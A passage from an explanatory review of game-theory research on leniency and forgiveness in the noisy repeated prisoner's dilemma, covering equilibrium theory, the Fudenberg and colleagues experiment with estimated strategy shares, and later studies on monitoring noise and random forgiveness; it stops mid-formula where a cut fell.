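Contrite tit-for-tat is a cooperative equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5, although Fudenberg and colleagues state that Always Defect is the only equilibrium there. Grim, tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and the lenient strategies are not equilibria at that ratio. Against a contrite partner, a player in good standing expects 6.47 points from cooperating and 6.42 from defecting once and then making amends, so the incentive to cooperate is only 0.05 points. A single deviation doesn't pay in the strategy's other situations either.

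### Why bad luck has to be punished

In every cooperative equilibrium in the table, players sometimes punish a partner who meant to cooperate. If both are following the strategy, each can be certain that the other's first defection was an accident. They punish it anyway because, if nobody did, players could gain by defecting deliberately.

Intending to defect gains a player 1.5 points and raises the chance of an actual defection from 1/8 to 7/8. To deter this, an actual defection must reduce the player's expected future earnings by at least 2.3 points (1.5 / (3/4 × 7/8)). Players who always intend to cooperate still defect by accident in one round out of eight, and they must face the same reduction because their partner can't tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. If the partner excused defections that were probably accidents, deliberate ones would go unpunished too.

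Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out this logic for price-fixing in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, which may fall because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. When the price is low enough, the firms fight a temporary price war. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, but the firms fight it anyway because the prospect of price wars deters cheating. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1990) generalised the method. They split a player's expected payoff into today's payoff and a future value attached to each possible signal. The values of 34.1, 29.4 and 6 for lenient Grim are future values of this kind.

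Punishment can be less wasteful than a price war, which hurts everybody. In the first table, a win-stay, lose-shift pair together loses 12 points in the round that punishes A's accident, because both players defect. A contrite pair loses only 6, because B gains part of what A loses. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin developed the general idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994).

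A folk theorem describes which outcomes patient players can sustain as equilibria. Without noise, they can sustain any average payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation by agreeing on a sequence of moves and threatening to defect for ever if anyone departs from it. The 1994 theorem extends this to public monitoring with errors, provided that the signals help players tell who deviated. The group can then punish the likelier offender in ways that benefit the others, and the loss from mistaken punishment can shrink towards nothing as players become more patient. The prisoner's dilemma with switched actions meets the condition because each player's action is visible separately. The highest average payoff is then 5.25 points a round instead of 6, because the accidents themselves still lower payoffs.

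However, a continuation probability of 7/8 is some way short of unlimited patience. Fudenberg and colleagues note that no theorem describes all the equilibria of a noisy game at a fixed continuation probability like this one, so theorists have to check strategies one at a time.

### Why noise can favour cooperation

Errors reduce what cooperators earn, but they strengthen the evolutionary case for cooperation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group using another strategy cannot spread.

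Without errors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically among themselves, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they are common enough, defectors can take over. Errors make the two cooperative types earn different amounts. Sigmund models these two types alongside players who always defect and finds that, with errors, the cooperative types settle into a stable mixture when no defectors are present. If defectors arrive while there are enough tit-for-tat players, the shares of all three types rise and fall in cycles, and the defectors never take over completely.

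Fudenberg and Maskin made a stronger argument in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990). A population can be stuck in an unproductive routine if any attempt at something better triggers a harsh punishment. But once an error has triggered that punishment, two players lose nothing by trying to cooperate, and those who succeed earn more than everybody else. Under their assumptions, which include vanishingly rare errors, evolutionary stability predicts cooperation. Errors also weaken the case for Grim and similar strategies, because each error greatly lowers their users' payoffs.

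In *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1989), Robert Boyd found that errors allow cooperative strategies to be evolutionarily stable, but that uncooperative strategies can be stable as well. On his account, a population that starts out defecting might therefore keep defecting.

### Many equilibria and no clear prediction

Methods for selecting one equilibrium give different predictions at the intermediate ratios, 2 and 2.5. Evolutionary models in which players remember only the last round predict defection at these ratios and win-stay, lose-shift at 4. Fudenberg and Maskin's argument predicts cooperation at all three, but not which strategies people will use to achieve it.

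A third approach is to choose between tit-for-tat and steady defection by assuming the partner is equally likely to play either. Using the payoffs calculated by Fudenberg and colleagues, defecting is slightly better at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 (4.8 points against 4.7 for tit-for-tat), while tit-for-tat is better at 2.5 (7.7 against 6.5). This rule had predicted cooperation well in experiments without noise. But its cooperative option is tit-for-tat, which is not lenient and is not an equilibrium in the noisy game.

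None of these approaches singles out lenient strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues found that at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, even a version of lenient Grim that defects in the first round to exploit the partner's patience is an equilibrium. At that ratio, letting a first defection pass and never cooperating again after one are each a best reply to a partner who does the same.

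## Do people become lenient and forgiving when defections can be accidents?

Theory permits both patience and endless punishment at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, so only experiments can show how people behave. The main evidence comes from an experiment with 384 volunteers that Fudenberg and colleagues ran at Harvard between September 2009 and October 2010.

### The experiment

Between 12 and 32 people took part in each session, playing anonymously at computers. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Most people played eight to eleven games of about eight rounds each. Nobody met the same partner twice, or anyone who had already played with one of their earlier partners, so a reputation for toughness or patience could not carry over from one game to the next.

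Cooperating always cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. Each ratio had a treatment with an error rate of 1/8, and the ratio of 4 also had treatments with error rates of 1/16 and zero. Everyone in a session played the same treatment, so the comparisons are between different groups of people. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and players earned $22 on average, including a $10 show-up fee.

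Fudenberg and colleagues called the two choices A and B in the instructions to avoid loaded words. Players learned about their own accidents but not their partner's. Play changed with experience in some treatments, so most of the results come from each player's last four games, roughly the final third of a session.

### What people did

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency by looking at cases where both players had cooperated until one defected in the previous round, and counting how often the other player cooperated again. To measure forgiveness, they looked at players who had started by cooperating, had then cooperated while the partner defected, and had defected themselves in the previous round, and counted how often these players went back to cooperating. The forgiveness measure doesn't account for the partner's most recent move, so some of the players who did not forgive were facing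 someone who was still defecting.

| Ratio | Error rate | Players | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

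The authors' manuscript gives leniency at a ratio of 1.5 as 17 per cent in the text and 29 per cent in the table. The web appendix also gives 29 per cent, and 30 per cent for both the last two games and the last six, so 17 is probably an error. By either figure, leniency is far lower at 1.5 than at the other ratios.

People cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds at a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation has almost no theoretical support, and in 49 to 61 per cent at the higher ratios with the same error rate. Cooperation rose most between 1.5 and 2. This is evidence against the rule that people choose between tit-for-tat and steady defection as if their partner were equally likely to play either, which predicts a jump between 2 and 2.5. First-round cooperation was almost the same at 2 and 2.5, and the rise in overall cooperation between them was only marginally significant (p = 0.058). The results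 also contradict the evolutionary models in which players remember only the last round, since these predict defection at both 2 and 2.5.

Leniency more than doubled between 1.5 and 2 and then levelled off. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect a jump there. A partner who cooperates in round one and defects in round two should leave a player as suspicious as before the game began. At a ratio of 1.5, 46 per cent of players chose to defect in round one, which is above the 33 per cent cut-off at which trusting a partner stops being worthwhile. At the other three ratios, between 21 and 25 per cent did so, and the cut-offs are 50, 60 and 75 per cent. A player who knew how the others behaved should therefore have punished at 1.5 and been patient everywhere else. (This treats everyone who opened with a defection as a steady defector, which is too simple, but the gaps are wide.)

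Forgiveness rose at a higher ratio, from 18 per cent at 2 to 33 per cent at 2.5. This may be why overall cooperation was somewhat higher at 2.5, even though about as many people started out cooperating as at 2.

### Working out strategies from choices

These percentages show how people reacted in particular situations, but not what strategies they were following. Asking people to pick a strategy from a menu would have been awkward, because none of the strategies that look back only one round are lenient, and there are too many that look back two rounds to list. Fudenberg and colleagues instead estimated the strategies from people's choices, using a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) call it the structural frequency estimation method in *It's the thought that counts*.

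The method starts from a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each person uses one of them throughout the last four games but sometimes makes a mistake in following it. These mistakes are slips in what the person chooses, and come on top of the switches that the computer makes. If m is the chance of a slip, the probability of a person's choices under a given strategy is

(1 − m)^(choices that fit) × m^(choices that do not fit)

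Suppose someone makes 32 choices, of which 30 fit tit-for-two-tats and 24 fit Grim, and m is 9 per cent. A choice is then about ten times as likely to fit the person's true strategy as to depart from it. Grim fits six fewer choices, so the 32 choices are about a million times as likely under tit-for-two-tats as under Grim.

In a mixed population, a share p(s) of people use strategy s. The probability of one person's choices is then p(s) times their probability under s, summed over all strategies. Multiplying these sums across everyone gives the probability of the whole data set. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the shares and the value of m that make this probability as large as possible. In the noisy treatments, the estimated slip rate was between 9 and 12 per cent.

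The errors in the game help identify players' strategies because they show how people respond to defections. Without errors, two players who cooperate in every round look the same whether they are using Grim, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. The researchers could also see every intended choice, which the partners could not.

Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 strategies. They took some from the theoretical literature and added others after reading players' own accounts, including lenient strategies, "exploitive" ones that defect in round one and then behave well, and one that cooperates once and then always defects. They tested their method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and every estimated share was within four percentage points of the true share. But the method may miss strategies used by fewer than about 5 per cent of people.

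Only eleven of the 20 had a share significantly above zero at any ratio. The table gives the estimates in per cent.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5, error 1/8 | Ratio 2, error 1/8 | Ratio 2.5, error 1/8 | Ratio 4, error 1/8 | Ratio 4, error 1/16 | Ratio 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat, punishing for two rounds** | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
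| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats, punishing for two rounds** | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-three-tats** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| **Grim** | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| **Grim after two bad rounds in a row** | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| **Grim after three bad rounds in a row** | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
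| **Defect first, then tit-for-tat** | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The larger shares have standard errors of 4 to 10 percentage points, so the ranking of individual strategies is uncertain, but the totals are more reliable. With an error rate of 1/8, lenient strategies (counting unconditional cooperation) total 18 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 and between 60 and 63 per cent at the higher ratios. No single strategy exceeds 30 per cent at that error rate. Only a minority of players use tit-for-tat, which was the most common cooperative strategy in nearly all the earlier noise-free experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues re-analysed. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift at any of the four ratios, although evolutionary theory favours it at a ratio of 4. They had suspected this, because cooperating after both players have defected seems odd to most people.

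About two-thirds of players in the noisy games used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with about a quarter in the games without noise. A separate statistical test, which does not depend on the list of strategies, supports this. The partner's choice two rounds earlier clearly affected players' choices at both error rates, but had no significant effect when there were no errors.

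People could also be lenient without a long memory by forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. When Fudenberg and colleagues added nine versions of that strategy to their list of candidates, those versions accounted for an estimated 10 to 19 per cent of players at the three higher benefit-to-cost ratios, while lenient strategies with longer memories accounted for 43 to 57 per cent.

### What players said they were doing

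After the last game, players could describe their strategy in writing. Their comments, in the web appendix by Fudenberg and colleagues, show them reasoning about accidents much as people do in the theory. One player at a ratio of 2.5 explained overlooking a defection by writing "maybe he meant to do A so he doesn't yet deserve retaliation". Another assumed that one defection was an error but, after two in a row, would "assume he is a selfish jerk" and defect for the rest of the game. Several used the phrase "benefit of the doubt".

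A few players went further. One applied Bayes' rule informally, thinking that a defection after one round of mutual cooperation was probably deliberate but that one after five or more rounds was very unlikely to be. A player at a ratio of 4 followed something close to contrite tit-for-tat, cooperating after defecting by accident to "make it up to the other person" and accepting a defection in reply as fair. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 strategies, so the estimates don't show how many others played this way.

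Nobody who commented on the treatment with a ratio of 1.5 attributed a partner's defection to chance, although accidents were just as common there. Several of them defected almost all the time because it was safe. Comments were optional, and people may tidy up their reasons afterwards, so the comments are better evidence that such reasoning occurred than of how common it was. They also helped determine which strategies were on the list, so they do not independently confirm the estimates.

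### More leniency, less cooperation

In the three treatments with a ratio of 4, people were more lenient when errors were possible. Leniency was 42 per cent without errors, 77 per cent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent at 1/8, though the difference between no errors and 1/8 is only borderline significant (p = 0.052). The estimated strategies show a sharper contrast after excluding people who seem to cooperate unconditionally, who make up most of the lenient share in the game without errors. Lenient strategies then account for 16 per cent of players without errors, 83 per cent at 1/16 and 57 per cent at 1/8.

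Overall cooperation did not change in step with leniency. It was about the same without errors (78 per cent) as at an error rate of 1/16 (82 per cent), but fell to 59 per cent at 1/8. Part of the reason is that accidents were more frequent. In an eight-round game with two players, chance switches one action on average at an error rate of 1/16 and two at 1/8. If both players mean to cooperate, and each accident goes unpunished as often as first defections did in the experiment, there is no punishment in 77 per cent of games with one accident, but in only 44 per cent of games with two.

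More people also refused to cooperate at all. At 1/8, 23 per cent of players used either Always Defect or a similar strategy that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, compared with about 10 per cent at 1/16. These people hardly affect the leniency figures, which cover only pairs who had been cooperating, but they directly lower overall cooperation.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that people were, if anything, a little more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8 (p = 0.071). This surprised them, because a defection is less likely to be an accident when accidents are rarer. But players also chose to defect less often at 1/16, with 13 per cent doing so in round one compared with 24 per cent at 1/8. By Bayes' rule, about 69 per cent of the defections seen in round one were deliberate in both treatments. So a player who knew how often others chose to defect had no more reason to excuse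 a first-round defection at 1/8 than at 1/16.

### Did leniency pay?

Fudenberg and colleagues used simulations to calculate what each strategy would earn, on average, against the mix of strategies that people had used. The table shows the expected points per game for some of these strategies at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
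| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| **Grim** | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| **Grim after two bad rounds in a row** | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| **Grim after three bad rounds in a row** | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| **Always Defect** | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| **Defect first, then tit-for-two-tats** | 1.9 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 29.7 |
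| **Defect first, then Grim after three bad rounds** | 2.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 | 28.9 |

At a ratio of 1.5, Always Defect earned the most. At each of the higher ratios, the best strategy that people used was lenient. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats beat Always Defect by 8.6 points a game, or about 29 cents.

Leniency helped players who never forgive a lot. At a ratio of 4, ordinary Grim earned 24 points, but waiting for three bad rounds in a row raised this to 29. Compared with tit-for-tat, which forgives at once, leniency added less than a point at a ratio of 4 and almost nothing at 2.5. Tit-for-tat did well probably because most of the other players were lenient, so its retaliation seldom started a long run of mutual punishment. Players lost points mainly by punishing a single defection forever, and either leniency or forgiveness was enough to avoid most of that loss.

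Patience can also be exploited, and some strategies in the table do this by defecting in round one and then playing a lenient strategy. They would have earned slightly more than anything people used, by about 5 per cent at a ratio of 2, 0.9 per cent at 2.5 and 0.2 per cent, or a fifth of a cent per game, at 4. The estimates show no significant use of these strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that opening with a defection may not fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate, and that such a small gain would be hard to notice, but they leave the question open.

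Some players still tried to abuse the benefit of the doubt. In the comments that Fudenberg and colleagues collected, several described cooperating for a few rounds and then defecting once so that it would look like an accident. One would "slip in a few B's" (defections), and another did so about every fourth round. None of the 20 strategies in the estimation does this. The exploitative ones defect in round one, in alternate rounds or from round two onwards. The estimation would have treated a well-timed defection in the middle of a game as a slip, so it can rule out some kinds of exploitation but not the kind these players described.

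### Why some people always defected

Patience was profitable at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, yet 23 per cent of players there seem to have used Always Defect. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning. Defecting is the best reply for a player who believes that others will defect whatever happens, and noise makes this belief hard to correct, because the player can dismiss a partner's cooperation as an error. Doubt about intentions can therefore preserve a bad opinion of others as well as a good one. For example, one habitual defector at a ratio of 2.5 assumed that "any playing of A [cooperation] was unintentional".

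Such people also almost never saw how a partner would respond to steady cooperation. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, between 9 and 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of all their rounds. How they opened a game did not detectably depend on whether their last partner had opened with cooperation. Players in general were modestly responsive. In the treatments with an error rate of 1/8, 72 per cent cooperated in the first round after meeting a partner who had opened with cooperation, compared with 65 per cent after meeting one who had not. Grim players can also fail to learn how a partner would respond to cooperation, because they never give a second chance.

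Strategy is a better explanation than generosity for the patience in these games. If generosity explained it, generous players would overlook defections and selfish ones would defect throughout. At the end of each session, Fudenberg and colleagues had everyone play a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. Those who gave more were no more lenient than the rest and were not consistently more forgiving, and at the three higher ratios they did not cooperate more. Rand and colleagues suggest that many lenient players were trying to infer their partners' intentions.

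### The replication

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated a number of published experiments, including the one by Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*. The replication of that experiment succeeded by the project's criterion, an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. Anna Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replication project.

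A verdict of this kind rests on a single statistical comparison. It adds confidence in the experiment but cannot confirm all of its findings, because the effect of the benefit-to-cost ratio, the effect of noise on leniency and the estimated mix of strategies are separate results. The strategy shares in particular depend on which strategies the researchers chose to include in the estimation. Fudenberg and colleagues have put their data in a public archive, so anyone can re-estimate the shares with a different set.

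## Does the finding hold for other kinds of noise and other ways of reading the data?

In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, chance changed players' actions, and both players saw the result. Most of the other experiments left the actions unchanged but gave players unreliable information about them. People still forgave many bad signals in most of these experiments, but not when the noise affected their payoffs. Researchers disagree about whether people forgive by weighing a partner's record or by something closer to choosing at random.

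### Signals that both players see

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) gave both players the same noisy signal, which depended on both of their actions. As in Green and Porter's model of price-fixing, a bad signal did not show which player had defected. Players earned less as the noise increased. Their earnings were below the highest payoff that theory allows in equilibrium when there was little noise, and above it when there was a lot. So in the noisiest games, they cooperated more than purely selfish players could have kept up.

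To estimate strategies, Aoyagi and Fréchette assumed that players switch between cooperating and punishing when the signal crosses some threshold. In the best-fitting strategy, players compare only the latest signal with a single threshold. Such a player does not wait for a second bad signal, and can be lenient only by setting the threshold so that only a very bad signal leads to punishment.

Aoyagi and colleagues changed only the monitoring and found that players cooperated whether it was perfect, public or private. Under public and private monitoring, which are noisy, players used more complex and more lenient strategies than under perfect monitoring, and this made up for some of the earnings lost to noise. This agrees with what Fudenberg and colleagues found and extends it to private monitoring, where a player who punishes a bad signal may look like an unprovoked defector.

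### Do people retaliate more when signals are better?

The accuracy of a signal affects the case for retaliating in two opposite ways. When signals are often wrong, a bad signal is weak evidence, which is a reason to excuse it. But partners then have less to fear from defecting, so deterring them takes a stronger response to each bad signal.

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested how 224 students at the University of Tokyo responded to the accuracy of signals about their partner's actions. Cooperating cost a player 10 points and gave the partner 55. After each round there was a 29/30 chance of another, so a game lasted 30 rounds on average. Each player received a private signal of the partner's action, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent for the other half.

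They measured retaliation as the difference between how often people cooperated after a good signal and after a bad one. Call this difference w, and the accuracy of the signal p. Defecting saves a player 10 points now and raises the chance that the partner sees a bad signal by 2p − 1. The partner is then less likely to cooperate in the next round, which costs the player 29/30 × (2p − 1) × w × 55 points on average. The saving and the loss are equal when

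w = 10 / (29/30 × (2p − 1) × 55)

This is 23.5 percentage points when signals are 90 per cent accurate and 47 points when they are 70 per cent accurate. The table compares these values with what people did.

| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| **Cooperation after a good signal** | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| **Cooperation after a bad signal** | 56.0% | 43.7% |
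| **Retaliation (difference in points)** | 36.5 | 28.9 |
| **Retaliation that just deters defection** | 23.5 | 47.0 |

People retaliated more than they needed to when signals were accurate, but much too little when signals were poor. With poor signals, a player who defected against an average partner saved 10 points and lost only about 6, so defecting left the player better off.

The evidence that people retaliate more when signals are more accurate is weak. The difference between 36.5 and 28.9 points is statistically significant across all choices (p = 0.023), but only marginally so after averaging each person's choices (p = 0.079). Among people whose choices best fit some version of generous tit-for-tat, it is not significant. In a version of the paper from earlier in 2019, which compared accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent, Kayaba and colleagues concluded more firmly that people retaliate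 more when signals are more accurate. Neither version supports the theoretical prediction that people retaliate more when signals are less accurate.

People were lenient at both levels of accuracy, but they cooperated less often after a bad signal when signals were less accurate. Bayes' rule helps to explain why. Noisier signals give players more reason to excuse a bad one, but players in the noisier treatment also defected more, which cancelled that reason. A bad signal was about as likely to follow a real defection in that treatment (61 per cent) as in the other (62 per cent). Fudenberg and colleagues' data show the same pattern at their two error rates.

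### When a signal can prove a defection

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, compared two treatments, in one of which players could sometimes be certain that a partner had defected. They analysed the choices of 136 students at the University of Konstanz. In both treatments the players saw a signal of each player's action, each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the continuation probability was 0.8. The errors were independent in one treatment and correlated in the other, where the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action. A cooperator who saw two different signals in the correlated treatment therefore knew that the partner had defected.

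The certainty made people much less lenient. Some players cooperated, then saw a good signal about their own action and a bad one about their partner's. These players cooperated again 79 per cent of the time when errors were independent, but only 33 per cent of the time when errors were correlated. Forgiveness was low in both treatments. After defecting, players returned to cooperation in 11 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the signals.

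Overall cooperation was about the same with correlated errors (78 per cent) as with independent ones (79 per cent), although Bao and colleagues had expected correlation to raise it. With correlated errors, an estimated 40 per cent of players cooperated until the two signals differed and then defected for ever, so they punished only real defections but never forgave them. Cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 points with independent errors.

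With independent errors, the estimates classify 76 per cent of players as unconditional cooperators. This share may be too high, because the estimates use only the first five rounds of each game, and a very patient player may have no reason to punish that early. Even so, people were more lenient than was safe. Cooperating cost 8 points and gave the partner 18 on average. By the calculation used for the Tokyo experiment, players who punish for one round at a time would have had to defect after nearly every bad signal to deter a selfish partner, yet they let about four in five pass. All pairs could chat for two minutes before each game, which may have created some goodwill.

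### Noisy payoffs

Sometimes players receive no signal of a partner's action and must infer it from their own earnings. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a game with exact payoffs with one in which the computer added a random number between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff. Before this adjustment, each player earned 48 points from mutual cooperation and 25 from mutual defection, while someone who defected on a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 13. A cooperator who received 30 points could therefore have met either a defector or another cooperator. Each player also chose a benchmark and learned whether the partner's earnings were above or below it.

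This kind of noise reduced cooperation from 68 to 40 per cent of rounds. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the very first round, but their cooperation rates diverged as they gained experience. Players misjudged their partner's action about a third of the time when their own earnings were ambiguous. By the last three games, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat in the group without noise and Always Defect in the group with it.

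Noisy payoffs barely changed how lenient players were. With noise, players cooperated after 15 per cent of the defections they perceived, against 14 per cent without noise. Evans and Sesmero suggest that players with noisy payoffs gave each other the benefit of the doubt more often. Cooperation after a perceived defection did make up a larger share of all decisions with noise (8.3 per cent, against 4.4 per cent without), but players with noisy payoffs also perceived many more defections.

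Evans and Sesmero point out that Aoyagi and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in cooperation between perfect and private monitoring. One possible reason is that players in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment knew how accurate their signals were, while players with noisy payoffs had to draw their own inferences and could not know how well their partners were drawing theirs. The evidence on noisy payoffs is also more limited, with 80 people in seven sessions, only three of which had noise.

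### What a generous partner achieves

*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) tests whether generosity helps, which is a separate question from whether people are generous. The experimenters chose the partner's strategy. In each of 53 rounds, a participant gave a partner between 0 and 10 coins, each worth twice as much to the partner as to the giver. The partner was a computer program that opened with six coins and then either returned exactly what it had last received or added one coin. In the treatments with noise, the computer removed two coins from somebody's gift in eight of the rounds, and only the giver knew.

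Noise reduced cooperation only when the partner was strictly reciprocal. Participants gave this partner 7.6 coins a round without noise and between 4.6 and 5.5 with it. They gave the generous partner 6.8 coins without noise and between 6.3 and 6.8 with it. Noise also made them think worse of the strict partner but not of the generous one. In an earlier experiment with gains as well as losses, the researchers did not find that the generous partner received more coins under noise, although the pair together earned more.

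Participants believed that they were playing with another person, and the program varied its response times to support this impression. Only one participant seemed suspicious. The deception allowed the researchers to hold the partner's behaviour constant, but the results do not show how often real people add a coin, or whether they would keep doing so if others took advantage of them. The program had no stake in its earnings and could not change its strategy. Averaged over all treatments, the generous program earned little more than the strict one (7.97 guilders a round against 7.86), and the gains from its generosity went almost entirely to the participants.

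### Waiting for evidence or forgiving at random

The evidence that people wait for a second or third defection comes mainly from the strategy estimation method that Fudenberg and colleagues used, which can find only strategies on the researchers' list. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, argues that a strategy missing from the usual lists, "semi-grim", explains behaviour better. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with a fixed probability when only one player defected, whichever player it was.

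Suppose a player lets a defection pass 30 per cent of the time and has no separate rule for second ones. If the estimation considers only fixed strategies, it has to assign the player to one of them, and someone who happens to let one defection pass and then punishes the next looks just like a tit-for-two-tats player.

The choice of list can change the answer. Romero and Rosokha (2023) give an example in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, from an earlier experiment without noise. For the same treatment, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 per cent of players used tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent were semi-grim.

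Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments and found defectors and two kinds of semi-grim player, who differ in how readily they cooperate in round one. In a simple version of the model, semi-grim players cooperate 90 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 30 per cent after one player has defected, and 10 per cent after mutual defection. Even with these numbers fixed in advance, the model fitted inexperienced players significantly better, and experienced players slightly better, than the best mixture of fixed strategies, although the researchers picked that mixture separately for each treatment.

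This seriously challenges estimates from games without noise, but it challenges the finding about leniency less directly, because the regular pattern of 90, 30 and 10 per cent comes from games with perfect monitoring. Fudenberg and colleagues had also allowed for some randomness, and at the higher benefit-to-cost ratios far fewer of their players fitted generous tit-for-tat than fitted lenient strategies with longer memories. However, this test did not cover Breitmoser's strategy, because generous tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last action, while a semi-grim player also takes their own last action into account.

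Kayaba and colleagues studied a game with noise and included a much longer list of random strategies. Versions of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, accounted for 53 per cent of players with accurate signals and 59 per cent with poor ones. Lenient strategies with longer memories accounted for 38 and 21 per cent. Random forgiveness was therefore somewhat more common, but the difference was not significant with accurate signals and only marginally significant with poor ones. The list also contained many more versions of generous tit-for-tat than of the lenient strategies, which gave random forgiveness more chances to fit. Private monitoring may matter too, and the researchers say that they cannot identify why their results differ from those of Fudenberg and colleagues.

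### Asking players and grouping them

Romero and Rosokha instead had 124 people choose their probability of cooperating, to the nearest percentage point, in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The computer then played these strategies for them in a game without noise. Two-thirds of the strategies involved some randomness, but nobody built a semi-grim one, and only ten people came close even with a tolerance of 25 percentage points. The most common random strategies resembled tit-for-tat. One typical player cooperated 25 per cent of the time after being the only one to cooperate and 60 per cent after being the only one to defect, whereas a semi-grim player would cooperate equally often in both cases.

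When Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's list to the choices that these strategies had produced, they estimated semi-grim to be one of the most popular strategies, although no one had used it. The 20 fixed strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues gave better but still misleading estimates, because random versions of tit-for-tat were counted as tit-for-tat itself. Players became less random with experience. In further treatments that allowed strategies with longer memories, they also replaced some of the randomness with fixed rules based on more past rounds. Some apparent randomness may therefore be a substitute for a rule that needs more than one round of memory.

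Backhaus and Breitmoser object that people may behave differently when they commit to a strategy for many games at once, because they may prefer simple rules and can spread their risk over hundreds of rounds. The data give this objection some support. After a round in which only the partner defected, people cooperated 35 per cent of the time when they chose each action themselves, but 12 per cent of the time in the final games, when their stated strategies played for them. Learning could also explain the drop.

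Cluster analysis groups players whose choices are similar, so it needs neither a list of candidate strategies nor strategies stated by the players. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found five groups, close to Always Defect, tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat with an opening defection, Grim and unconditional cooperation. None of these strategies waits for a second defection before punishing. The groups also differed systematically from the pure strategies, and these differences matter for explaining the data.

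Backhaus and Breitmoser doubt that all the groups are real. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and the clustering method always found at least three types of coin. They add that Heller and Tubul's groups, apart from the defectors, are closer to semi-grim than to any fixed strategy.

### How to tell the two apart

A sharper test would look at players who have let one defection pass and then face another in the next round. Someone who plays tit-for-two-tats always excuses the first and never the second. Suppose instead that each player excuses any defection with a personal fixed chance q. The share of players who excuse the first is the average of q, and the share who excuse both is the average of q². Among those who excused the first, the share who also excuse the second is therefore

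(average of q²) / (average of q)

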